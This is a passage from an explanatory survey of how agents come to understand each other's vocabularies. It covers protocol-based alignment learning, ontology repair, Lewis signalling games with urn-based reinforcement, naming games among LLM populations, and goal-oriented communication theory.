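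Learning the last few words takes much of the time. In an earlier version of the experiments, from 2017, Chocron and Schorlemmer counted interactions until the F-score reached 0.8. The simple learner needed 187 interactions with eight constraints and 47 with twelve, while the reasoner needed 87 and 33. Rare words are especially hard to learn. In the 2020 experiments, when three of the twelve words were half as likely as the others to appear in the rules, the simple learner found the whole translation within 300 interactions in only about half the runs. Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest that agents could first practise until they know most of the words, then learn the rest while doing real work.

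Large vocabularies also make each interaction slow, because the agent has to work out which of many candidate messages are possible. With 80 words, the program took too long for Chocron and Schorlemmer to run enough repetitions. For future work, they suggest dropping unlikely mappings from the table, or learning common words first and using them to work out the others.

### Starting from a faulty alignment

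A learner that already has an alignment from a matching program can start with the alignment's confidence values and correct them through experience. In their 2016 study of finite-state protocols, Chocron and Schorlemmer show how much harm one wrong mapping can do. The matcher Falcon-AO had paired the customer's *Single* with the travel agency's *RoundTrip*, with a confidence of 0.19. When the agency's program is waiting for the customer to say whether they want a return flight, this mapping gives the opposite of the correct answer.

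The experiment compared four agents over 60 interactions. An agent that relied on the alignment alone succeeded 30 per cent of the time, while one that ignored the alignment and learned from successful interactions succeeded 92 per cent of the time. A third agent used the alignment until it had its first successes to learn from, and its success rate was 81 per cent, lower than that of the agent that ignored the alignment. The best agent, at 96 per cent, also learned from failures.

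This last agent keeps a separate value for each reading in each state of the protocol. When an interaction fails, it updates the last reading it made by the rule

new value = 0.7 × old value − 0.3.

A wrong mapping with a starting value of 0.19 falls to about −0.17 after one failure. This is below 0, the value of a pair that the alignment doesn't list, so the agent tries something else. A wrong mapping with a starting value of 1 falls to 0.4 and then to −0.02, so the agent moves on only after two failures. For earlier readings in the same interaction, the agent replaces the −0.3 with 0.3 times the value of the best reading available at the next step. The value of an earlier reading therefore depends on whether the conversation made sense afterwards.

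On random protocols with 90 states, this agent reached about 90 per cent correct matches after roughly 60 interactions. An alignment with many missing mappings slowed it down more than one with many wrong mappings. The 2020 experiments with open protocols gave the opposite result. Chocron and Schorlemmer varied the precision and recall of the starting alignment and counted the runs that found the whole translation in fewer than 200 interactions. Higher precision helped, but higher recall at the same precision seemed to do harm. With 12 words and a precision of 0.2, the simple learner did better with about two correct mappings and ten wrong ones (a recall of 0.2) than with all 12 correct mappings and 48 wrong ones.

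The difference between the two studies probably comes from the protocols. In a finite-state protocol, only a few words are possible at each point, so a wrong mapping seldom points to one of them. An open protocol leaves most words possible most of the time, so the learner can keep acting on a wrong mapping. The learner in the open-protocol study applies the softmax function to the alignment's values, which gives a mapping listed with confidence 1 a starting value about 2.7 times that of an unlisted pair. At a punishment of 0.3, the learner switches to the correct mapping only after the protocol has ruled out the wrong one three more times than the correct one. Until then, every misreading also corrupts what it learns about other words. The reasoner performed significantly better with alignments full of wrong mappings, perhaps because it can set a value to zero at once.

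### When only one side learns

In most of the experiments both agents were learning, so each became easier to talk to over time. This is unusual outside a simulation. A newcomer normally has to learn the language of an established community, and an overseer studying a trained AI system would often face a partner that doesn't adapt. Chocron and Schorlemmer tested this with a "lazy" partner that interprets each message by picking at random from the possible readings. With 12 words and 8 constraints, the learning agent still improved its translation, and the reasoner did particularly well. The partner kept misunderstanding the learner, but its own messages followed its protocol as it saw the conversation, which was enough for the learner to improve.

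*Inferring Commitment Semantics in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2018) studies an agent that learns only by observing a community. The members already understand one another, so the agent's evidence contains no misunderstandings between them. The agent tries to learn which words create, cancel or release commitments. For example, *Offer* may commit a seller to deliver an item if the buyer pays, and *Withdraw* may cancel that commitment. If the agent sees a seller say *Offer*, a buyer say *Pay* and the seller say *Withdraw*, it may wrongly conclude that *Offer* is a promise to withdraw after payment.

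Chocron and Schorlemmer show that an observer can't tell keeping a commitment from cancelling it by observation alone. The observer can learn a specification that is good enough for taking part but still wrong. To learn the correct one, it needs something extra, such as a community that keeps its commitments more often than it cancels them, visible punishments, or known rules about when a member may cancel. According to Chocrón's thesis, this method also becomes very slow with larger vocabularies.

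### Recipes in English and Spanish

Randomly generated protocols have no subject matter, and their translated copies match perfectly. In *Vocabulary Alignment for Collaborative Agents* (2018), Chocron and Pareti tried the approach on instructions written by people. They took wikiHow cooking recipes available in both English and Spanish, and turned each into a list of steps with rules about which steps must come before others. They kept only the pairs whose steps depended on each other in the same way, which left 327 pairs.

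Two agents share the work of a recipe. When one completes a step, it describes the step to the other in its own language, and the receiver must decide which of its own steps this was. The structure of one recipe is often not enough to decide this. In a recipe for tea, getting a tea bag and getting hot water can come in either order, and both must come before putting the bag in the cup. Agents that confused the first two steps could follow the order and still end up with two tea bags and no water.

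Whole sentences rarely recur across recipes, so the agents learn which words correspond. When an agent receives a sentence, it raises its confidence in pairings between the words of that sentence and the words of every step that is currently possible. The earlier learners instead penalised impossible readings. To compare two sentences, the agent finds the pairing of their words with the highest total confidence. It corrects for how common each word is, because frequent words would otherwise seem to match everything, and lowers the score if the sentences differ in length. Known words also help the agent learn unknown ones. For example, an agent that has matched *cup* with *taza* can recognise *cup of barley* as *taza de cebada*, and so connect *barley* with *cebada*.

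Chocron and Pareti let the agents practise for up to 2,048 interactions, then tested them on 100 more without further learning. They counted a test as successful only if the agents matched steps that meant the same thing, so a test that ended with two tea bags and no water counted as a failure. The agents succeeded in nearly 80 per cent of the tests. After about 100 practice interactions, they already did better than agents using word pairs from the Oxford Spanish–English dictionary. With the older method, which learns about whole messages, the success rate stayed close to zero.

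This is the best evidence that learning from structure can produce matches with the right meaning, because only the correct matches keep working across many recipes. But the test recipes came from the same set as the practice recipes, which excluded all pairs with different structures. The dictionary was also a weak baseline, since it had no information about context. Chocron and Pareti were interested in cases where machine translation is unavailable.

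The word translations were less accurate than one might expect from the success rate. Measured against the dictionary, their precision rose from about 17 per cent to 60 per cent and stopped improving after 1,000 interactions. In a manual check of 400 translations, 64.2 per cent were correct. Some errors did not affect the cooking. *Xanthan gum* is *goma xantana* in Spanish, and since the two words always appeared together, an agent could pair *xanthan* with *goma* and still identify the right ingredient. Other errors came from spelling, as when a recipe asked for a *tea spoon* and the agent matched *tea* with *té*. Chocron and Pareti conclude that the alignments are good enough for cooking together but not for translating a recipe from scratch.

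### Repair with shared objects

If the parties can refer to the same objects, they don't need a protocol to determine which readings are possible. *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (Euzenat, 2017) studies four agents that sort the same objects into different hierarchies of classes. They start with random alignments, except that the top classes always match. In each game, one agent picks an object and asks another where it belongs in the first agent's hierarchy. The second agent classifies the object in its own hierarchy and uses the alignment to translate the answer. The game succeeds if the answer is a class that contains the object's true class. If the two classes exclude each other, the first agent repairs the mapping that produced the answer.

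The simplest repair deletes the faulty mapping. A more careful repair keeps any part that the failure hasn't disproved. If an agent has wrongly equated the other's *lodging* with its own *hotel*, and the object turns out to be a hostel, it can keep the claim that every hotel is lodging. It can also add mappings to broader and narrower classes, as long as these mappings follow from the old one and don't conflict with the object. Euzenat ran 10,000 games for each method and averaged the results of ten runs. The correct alignments contain 86 mappings.

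| Method | Mappings at the end | Successful games | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alignments, no repair | 54 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Deletion only | 6 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Careful repair | 41 | 99% | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Careful repair, with new random mappings | 66 | 96% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Careful repair, with new random mappings and vaguer answers | 67 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Precision and recall here also count mappings that follow logically from the ones listed. This probably explains the high recall of the random alignments, which are inconsistent and therefore imply many other mappings. The row for deletion shows that agents can have a high success rate with an uninformative alignment. Four agents form six pairs, so the six remaining mappings are probably just the ones between the top classes. An agent that answers every question with the top class is always correct,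 because that class includes everything.

Careful repair retains more of the correct mappings, but some wrong ones survive because the agents never use them. Suppose an agent has a wrong mapping for *lodging* but correct ones for *hotel* and *hostel*. If every object is a hotel or a hostel, the agent always answers from a specific mapping and never tests the general one. To fix this, Euzenat had agents skip the most specific mapping one time in five and give a vaguer answer. Precision then rose to 1 with every type of repair. The agents also replaced lost mappings with new random ones and kept a record of the discarded mappings so as not to try them again. Together, these changes brought the F-score to 0.83, compared with 0.26 for two programs that repair alignments by removing logical contradictions. Those programs had access to all the ontologies but to no objects.

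*Agent Ontology Alignment Repair through Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, a later paper by van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat, models the same game in a logic that describes how agents' knowledge changes. Euzenat's research group, mOeX, has since turned to other questions. Its *Cooperation* page lists projects for 2025 to 2027 on how beliefs and opinions spread through a population.

### Later work with people and generative AI

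No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the protocol-based method to agents built on language models. In the method's nearest successors, the parties share more than a procedure. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) describes a method for cases where one party may be a person, who can't sit through hundreds of rehearsals. A "Teacher" knows what it is looking for but can't search the database, so it must convey what it wants to a "Student" that can. For example, the Teacher might be a new doctoral student who wants to find senior researchers in a conference database whose categories she doesn't know. She gives the database one person from her group who fits and one who doesn't. The database returns everyone who matches its current interpretation of her request, she learns how good the result is, and she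 chooses the next pair of examples.

Only the Teacher sees the evaluation, because otherwise the Student could find the answer by trial and error without understanding the Teacher. Kondylidis and colleagues tested the method with software in both roles, using data about conferences, and found that the agents could reach an understanding in very few interactions. However, choosing the most informative examples had a drawback, because those examples were more likely to mean different things to the two agents. The two databases were incomplete in different ways, so a person who clearly fitted the category in one might not fit it in the other.

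*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) is about cases where people and generative AI systems use the same words for different concepts. Someone who asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old" may have bold shapes and little text in mind, while the system produces bright colours and cartoons. The authors propose that the system state its interpretation as a list of attributes, values and priorities, which the user can correct directly. The user might add that the amount of text matters, or say that the poster should look like a museum display and not a birthday invitation. The paper illustrates this framework with worked examples but does not test it in an experiment.

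It also depends on a meta-language, since the system and the user discuss the concept in English. Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that a system's stated interpretation accurately describes its internal state. A user could therefore correct every item on the list and get a better poster without learning which of the system's internal features produced the first one.

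## Conventions that form from nothing: Lewis signalling games

The waiter, the customer and the agents that shared recipes all had a language before they met, and only had to match one with another. Philosophers have long asked how a language could start when nobody has one. People couldn't have agreed on the first words without already having words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that speechless elders once held a parliament to settle the names of animals. In his book *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis answered that conventions need no agreement, not even an unspoken one.

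### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in several ways and gain from doing so. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and don't care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither friend can do better by changing plans alone.

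If the friends meet every week and always go to Luigi's, they have a convention. In Lewis's definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone keeps to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to keep to it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants any last person to keep to it too, once all the others do.
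5. Some incompatible regularity would have served as well, in that everyone would have wanted the last person to keep to that one if all the others did.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Driving on the right meets the conditions, but breathing doesn't because there is no alternative. The fourth condition explains why a convention lasts, and the fifth makes it arbitrary.

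Critics have disputed nearly every part of this definition. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, as the members of an isolated society might if they believed theirs was the only possible language. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore rejected the requirement of common knowledge. Cailin O'Connor argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely each outcome was to emerge. These objections matter for machines because two simple programs can satisfy the conditions about behaviour and payoffs, but it is doubtful that they expect anything of each other, let alone share common knowledge.

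### The signalling game

Lewis applied his theory to language through a game with a sender and a receiver. Suppose the customer and the waiter have no words, only a red coaster and a blue one. On each visit she wants either beer or wine, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She puts a coaster on the bar, and he looks at it and pours a drink. Both get a payoff of 1 if it is the drink she wanted and 0 otherwise. The drink she wants is the state, the coaster is the signal, and the drink he pours is the act.

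Because the players share the same payoff, neither can gain by misleading the other, as one could if their interests conflicted. Both players also see whether they have succeeded. Signalling is harder without this shared view of the outcome.

The customer has four possible strategies and the waiter has four, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the average payoff of each pair.

| | Red → beer, blue → wine | Red → wine, blue → beer | Always beer | Always wine |
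|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beer → red, wine → blue** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Beer → blue, wine → red** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always red** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always blue** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Six of the 16 pairs are equilibria. Two of them, which Lewis called signalling systems, have a payoff of 1 because each state has its own signal and each signal prompts the right act. They are strict equilibria, since a player who changes strategy alone does worse. The other four, in the bottom right corner of the table, are pooling equilibria. She shows the same coaster whatever she wants, and he pours the same drink whatever she shows. He pours the right drink only half the time, but neither player can improve on this alone, because her signal carries no information and he ignores it. There are also equilibria in which both players choose at random.

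With *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts, each player has *n*<sup>*n*</sup> strategies, and *n*! of the strategy pairs are signalling systems. That is 6 of 729 pairs for three states, and 40,320 of about 281 trillion for eight.

A third kind of equilibrium, called partial pooling, appears once there are three states. Suppose the customer may also want water, and there is a green coaster. She shows red for both beer and wine, and for water she shows blue or green at random. When he sees red, he pours beer or wine at random, and when he sees blue or green, he pours water. She always gets water when she wants it, and when she wants beer or wine she gets the right one half the time, so the average payoff is 2/3.

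If she tried to improve the code by using blue only for wine and green only for water, she would never get wine, because he still pours water when he sees blue. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, work through this case and find that the average payoff falls to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if he alone starts to treat blue as an order for wine. The two players would have to change together, and they have no way to arrange that.

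The seemingly spare coaster causes the trouble because it is in use. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that no signal goes unused in partial pooling. If she always showed green for water and never blue, he could reserve blue for wine without reducing their current success, and she could then begin to use it.

### Learning with urns

Lewis's players can reason about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether much simpler learners could also develop a signalling system. The usual model is a form of reinforcement learning in which a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to the rewards it has brought so far. Researchers picture this as drawing balls from urns. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still starts from this model.

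The customer has one urn for each drink she might want, and each urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. The waiter has one urn for each coaster, and each of his starts with one ball marked *beer* and one marked *wine*. When the customer wants wine, she draws a ball from her wine urn and shows the coaster of that colour. The waiter draws a ball from his urn for that coaster and pours the drink marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the drink was right, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If it was wrong, they add nothing.

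The table shows the contents of the urns after each round. It lists red balls before blue in her urns, and beer before wine in his.

| Round | What happens | Her beer urn | Her wine urn | His red urn | His blue urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | She wants wine and shows red; he pours wine | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
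| 2 | She wants beer and shows red; he pours wine | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | She wants beer and shows blue; he pours beer | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.556 |
| 4 | She wants wine and shows red; he pours wine | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.587 |

The success in round 1 was pure luck, but it makes red a little more likely to stand for wine in later rounds. After round 4, she shows red three times in four when she wants wine, and he pours wine three times in four when he sees red. If he had poured beer in round 2, they would have started to use red for both drinks.

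Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that two players who learn this way, with two equally likely states, converge on a perfect code with probability 1, meaning that the share of successful rounds tends to 1. If the urns start equal, each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability 1/2.

The proof uses the fact that each success adds the same pairing on both sides. The number of red balls in her wine urn always equals the number of wine balls in his red urn, so four counts describe the whole game. Divide each by their total to get a share *x*, and let

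*Q* = *x*(beer, blue) × *x*(wine, red) − *x*(beer, red) × *x*(wine, blue).

*Q* is zero at the start, when the coasters carry no information, and about 0.10 after round 4. It reaches 0.25 if blue always stands for beer and red for wine, and −0.25 if the code is reversed. Argiento and colleagues show that a positive *Q* tends to rise and a negative one tends to fall, so any lean towards one code tends to grow. The players could in principle stay at *Q* = 0, but that balance is unstable and random draws upset it.

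The theorem is about the long run, and a few pairs take a very long time to approach a signalling system. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) reports 1,000 runs of this game, each a million rounds long. The success rate was typically above 0.999, but in three runs it was still below 0.8. Those three also approached a signalling system when run for longer.

These players don't satisfy Lewis's definition of a convention, since they have no expectations about each other. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, note that such players need not even know they are in a communication game. Still, their code is arbitrary and self-sustaining, the two features Lewis most wanted to explain. This supports the critics who think his definition requires people who follow a convention to know too much.

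### When practice ends in a poor code

The guarantee disappears with a third state. Barrett ran larger games 1,000 times each, for a million rounds, with all states equally likely.

| States and signals | Runs that failed to reach a signalling system |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Failed runs with three states settled at a success rate of about 2/3, and those with four states at about 3/4. In one three-state run, the sender ended up using two signals for state A, about 56 and 44 per cent of the time, and one signal for both B and C. The receiver answered the shared signal with the act for B 62 per cent of the time. This is the same partial pooling as in the example with water.

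Barrett says he counts a run as a failure if its success rate is below 0.8, but his figure for eight states matches the number of runs below 0.875. A code for eight states that merges just one pair has a success rate of 0.875, so it would pass a test set at 0.8. An experimenter who looked only at the success rate could mistake it for a complete code.

More practice reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. With four states, the failure rate fell from 95 per cent after 1,000 rounds to 32 per cent after 10,000 and 23 per cent after 100,000. It changed little after that, and 19 of 100 runs still failed after 100 million rounds.

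Hu and colleagues explain why learning leads to a signalling system when there are two states but can lead to partial pooling when there are three. Suppose we draw a line between a state and a signal if the players go on using that signal for that state. Hu and colleagues prove that learning can end in any pattern in which every state and every signal has at least one line, as long as no line joins a state that has several signals to a signal that has several states. With two states and two signals, only the signalling systems fit this description. If beer and wine shared the red coaster, no drink would be left for the blue one. With three states and three signals, two states can share one signal and the third state can have the other two, so partial pooling is possible.

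Unequal chances make things worse. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of several sets of probabilities.

| Chances of the three states | Runs with a perfect code | Success rates of the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 2/3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 0.8 (80% of runs) or 0.6 (8%) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 0.9 (63% of runs) or 0.8 (37%) |

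In the last row, no pair developed a complete code, yet every pair succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. A waiter who ignored the coasters and always poured the most popular drink would do as well as the worst pair. Barrett and Zollman suggest that players who choose the act most likely to be right are often rewarded, whatever signal they used. Several signals then come to stand for the common state, and this persists because failure carries no penalty.

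*Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals*, describes a similar effect in populations where successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. Suppose 90 per cent of customers want beer, half of all customers always show red, and the other half always show blue. Waiters who always pour beer are right 90 per cent of the time. A newcomer who pours beer for red and wine for blue is right only half the time, so his strategy dies out before many customers learn to use it. If beer and wine are equally popular, the other waiters are also right only half the time, so he loses nothing by paying attention to the coasters.

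Occasional random changes of strategy (mutations) help signalling evolve. If senders and receivers have equal, small mutation rates, signalling always evolves unless one of the two states has a probability above roughly 0.78 to 0.79. High stakes can help too, since a signal for a predator is useful even if predators are rare. In 1996 Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning a moral certainty (a probability of practically 1), but he admits at the end of the chapter that he was wrong.

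People seem to have similar difficulties. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports that small groups quickly formed conventions in the basic game, but did so less reliably when there were three states or when some states were more likely than others.

### Better ways to learn

Many of these failures come from the learning rule, not from the game. In the basic urn model, players never forget a success, even one that later proves to be part of a bad code. Barrett tried removing balls after a failure, always leaving at least one of each kind. With four states, the share of successful runs rose from 78 to 96 per cent when players added two balls for a success and removed one for a failure. It reached 99 per cent when they added one and removed one, but fell to 76 per cent when they removed two.

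The best balance also depends on the size of the game. With eight states, adding two after a success and removing one after a failure raised the share of runs in the highest band of success rates from 41 to 89 per cent. Adding one and removing one lowered it to about 19 per cent. The players probably fail so often at the start of a large game that harsh penalties wipe out what little they have learned.

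Adding extra signals also reduces failures. In runs with three states, a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and with a fifth signal there were no failures in 200 runs. When two states have begun to share a signal, the players still have a spare one to tell them apart, though the resulting code contains synonyms.

Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), changed what the urns stand for. The customer now has one urn for each coaster, filled with balls labelled with the drinks she has used that coaster to order. She tries the urns in a fixed sequence. If she wants wine, she draws from the red urn and shows the red coaster if the ball is labelled wine. Otherwise she tries the blue urn, and if no urn produces a match, she shows nothing. The waiter goes through the drinks in the same way.

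This prevents pooling because the drinks compete for each coaster. Once the red urn is full of balls for beer, she will rarely draw a wine ball from it, so she moves on to blue. In the older model she consults only her wine urn, which contains no record that red already stands for beer. Shearer proves that players who use the new rule reach a signalling system with probability 1, for any number of states and whatever the probability of each state. In simulations with five states, the rarest of which came up 1.3 per cent of the time, 99.1 per cent of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent after ten million rounds, which is far more than a person could play.

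### Making a code and reading one

In vocabulary alignment, both parties' words have settled uses before the first message, and those uses determine whether a translation is right. Chocron and Schorlemmer could therefore score their learners against a true translation. A signalling game starts with no correct meanings to learn. The players make the red coaster mean wine, and they could just as well have made it mean beer.

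This changes what an overseer can learn by taking part. Suppose an overseer plays the waiter, an AI system plays the customer, and both learn from the results. The overseer guesses that red stands for wine, and by luck the guess succeeds. That success makes the system more likely to use red for wine. By the end the overseer can read the code perfectly, but because the overseer helped to create it, the code is poor evidence of how the system would have used its signals with anyone else.

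Argiento and colleagues mention a simple arrangement in which the sender picks a code at random and never changes it, so only the receiver has to learn. A trained system whose internal settings no longer change is like that sender, and an overseer can learn how it uses its signals without influencing them. But if the system shows the same coaster for beer and wine, the overseer will never be able to tell from the coaster which drink it means, however much they practise. Two players who both adapt might have developed a separate signal for each drink.

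The basic game also starts with the categories already in place. The customer can tell wanting beer from wanting wine, and the waiter has a matching act for each, so they only have to create signals for these distinctions. In another of Barrett's models, the players develop a simple grammar based on word order, and the categories behind the terms form along with it. Barrett warns that these categories are not natural kinds, the groupings that exist in the world regardless of how anyone describes it, although they look like them. The players have drawn whatever distinctions happened to earn rewards. An overseer who found such categories in a machine's code would learn which distinctions had been useful in the game, but might learn little about how the machine divides up anything else.

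### Naming games

Signalling games usually have two players. In a naming game, a whole population has to agree on a name for something that every member can already identify. Luc Steels introduced games of this kind in the 1990s, and his robots built a vocabulary for the space around them.

In the simplest version, which Steels, Andrea Baronchelli and others analysed in 2006, each agent keeps a list of names for one object. Two agents meet at random. The speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has that name too, both delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. At first the agents collect many competing names, but eventually they all use the same one, even though they only interact in pairs. Groups of people have also settled on common names this way in experiments.

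Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models do the same. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, which the experimenters shuffled every time. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed both players' choices and the points from the agent's last five rounds, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. The experimenters used four models from 2023 and 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

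Groups of agents reached a common letter with each of the four models. Three models did so within 15 population rounds, a measure of time that adjusts for group size, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The letters didn't stand for anything, so these agents formed a convention without passing on any information about the world. They were also rewarded for matching and chose from a list they were given. The experiment therefore shows that language models can converge on a shared choice, which is only part of what the customer and the waiter have to do.

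The choice was also not entirely arbitrary, because some letters became the convention much more often than others, even in groups whose members had no measurable preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this in a game with only two letters, Q and M. In their first round, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which could be chance. They nearly always kept their letter after a success and switched after a failure. By the third round, M's share was 56.3 per cent.

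The bias came from how agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout, the agent chose Q 45.1 per cent of the time. Without bias, the two figures would be equal. The bias made successes with M more common, and these successes led more agents to choose it. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this. O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and on that view such a convention is less arbitrary than one that forms when agents favour neither letter.

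In a further experiment, Ashery and colleagues started each group in full agreement on one letter by giving every agent a memory of successful rounds with that letter alone. They then added agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to a majority of 67 per cent for Llama 2. Fewer agents were needed to overturn the weaker letter than the stronger one, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2 per cent is a single agent. An overseer who joined such a group and always used the same letter could change the convention they were there to observe.

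## Communicating toward a goal with a partner whose language is unknown

Suppose the partner has a settled language and won't change it, unlike the players in a signalling game, who built their code together. Suppose also that the procedure is unfamiliar, whereas the waiter who learned English words already knew how ordering a drink works, and that a party can tell only whether it is getting what it wants. In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. In an early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they imagined a radio message from an extraterrestrial. They also had in mind the everyday problem of a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer.

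If two parties communicate to achieve a goal, a misunderstanding matters only when it gets in the way of that goal. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) developed this idea into a general theory in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. They compare it to Wittgenstein's language games, such as the one in which a builder calls out "slab!" and an assistant brings one.

### Users, servers and goals

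The theory has three parties. The user has a goal, the server is the partner whose help the user needs, and the environment is everything else. In each round, every party sends messages to the others. A party's strategy is a rule that determines its next messages and internal state from its current state and the messages it has just received. The rule may involve chance.

A goal consists of a description of how the environment may behave and a referee, which is a rule for deciding whether the user has succeeded. The rule uses the environment's states, so the goal stays the same whatever language the server uses. Most of the theory concerns tasks that repeat without end, such as printing one document after another. The user achieves such a goal if it fails only a finite number of times, so early mistakes are allowed.

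A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it, whatever state the user and server start in, even if the user does not know that strategy. The Italian waiter is helpful to an English-speaking customer in this sense, because someone who knew Italian could order from him. The strategy must work from every starting state because failed attempts can leave the server in an unusual one. For example, a waiter would not count as helpful if he permanently refused to serve any customer who had once talked nonsense to him.

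A universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in a given class, so the user can follow it without knowing which of these servers it has. Such a strategy doesn't always exist. Goldreich and colleagues describe two printers, one that prints each bit as it receives it and one that flips each bit before printing it. Each is helpful to a user who knows which printer it is. But if the user never finds out what was printed, no single strategy works with both. If the environment reports whether the last bit was printed correctly, the user can start by sending bits unchanged and switch to sending them flipped after the first error.

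### Two demands on sensing

Goldreich and colleagues use the term sensing for the user's ability to tell from its own side whether it is making progress. Formally, a sensing function gives a verdict of 1 (all is well) or 0 (something is wrong) based on the user's own state. It has to meet two demands:

- **Safety:** if the user is not achieving the goal, then with probability 1 the verdict is 0 infinitely often. A failing strategy can't go on for ever without the user noticing.
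- **Viability:** for each server in the class, the user has some strategy with which, with probability 1, the verdict is 0 only finitely often.

Safety and viability are each easy to meet alone. A customer who sends back every glass meets safety, because she never accepts the wrong drink, but no way of ordering could satisfy her. If she accepts every glass instead, she meets viability but never discovers a mistake. Safety has to hold for every strategy she might try with every server she might face, while viability requires only one working strategy for each server.

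### Trying interpreters in turn

With safe and viable sensing, the user can follow a universal strategy. It lists all candidate strategies, which is possible in principle because all computer programs can be put in an infinite list. It follows the first strategy for a grace period, so that the effects of earlier mistakes can pass. If sensing then indicates a failure, the user moves to the next strategy on the list. Otherwise it keeps following the current one.

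A strategy on the list may contain an interpreter, a rule for translating what the user wants to say into the server's language. Suppose an English-speaking customer has overheard the words *birra*, *vino* and *acqua*. She knows they mean beer, wine and water, but not which is which, so there are six possible interpreters. Each evening she wants one of the drinks, says a word, and tastes what the waiter brings. She needs no grace period, because this waiter's response to an order doesn't depend on earlier ones. The third column gives her current words for beer, wine and water, in that order.

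| Evening | She wants | Interpreter | She says | She gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beer | 1: *acqua, birra, vino* | *acqua* | Water | Drop |
| 2 | Wine | 2: *acqua, vino, birra* | *vino* | Wine | Keep |
| 3 | Beer | 2 | *acqua* | Water | Drop |
| 4 | Water | 3: *vino, birra, acqua* | *acqua* | Water | Keep |
| 5 | Wine | 3 | *birra* | Beer | Drop |
| 6 | Beer | 4: *vino, acqua, birra* | *vino* | Wine | Drop |
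| 7 | Beer | 5: *birra, acqua, vino* | *birra* | Beer | Keep |
| 8 | Wine | 5 | *acqua* | Water | Drop |
| 9 onwards | Any | 6: *birra, vino, acqua* | The right word | The right drink | Keep |

She gets the wrong drink five times and then never again. She can taste whether a drink is right, so she needs no common language, and nobody has to tell her what a word means.

For the general proof, suppose that strategy number *i* on the list is viable with this server. If the user reaches it, sensing reports no failures after the grace period, so the user never leaves it. If the user never reaches it, the user has stayed with some earlier strategy for ever, which means that sensing has stopped reporting failures. In both cases, safety implies that the strategy the user stays with achieves the goal.

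Sensing may also raise a false alarm, which may lead the user to drop a good strategy. Goldreich and colleagues therefore have the user return to earlier strategies, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### The cost of trying everything

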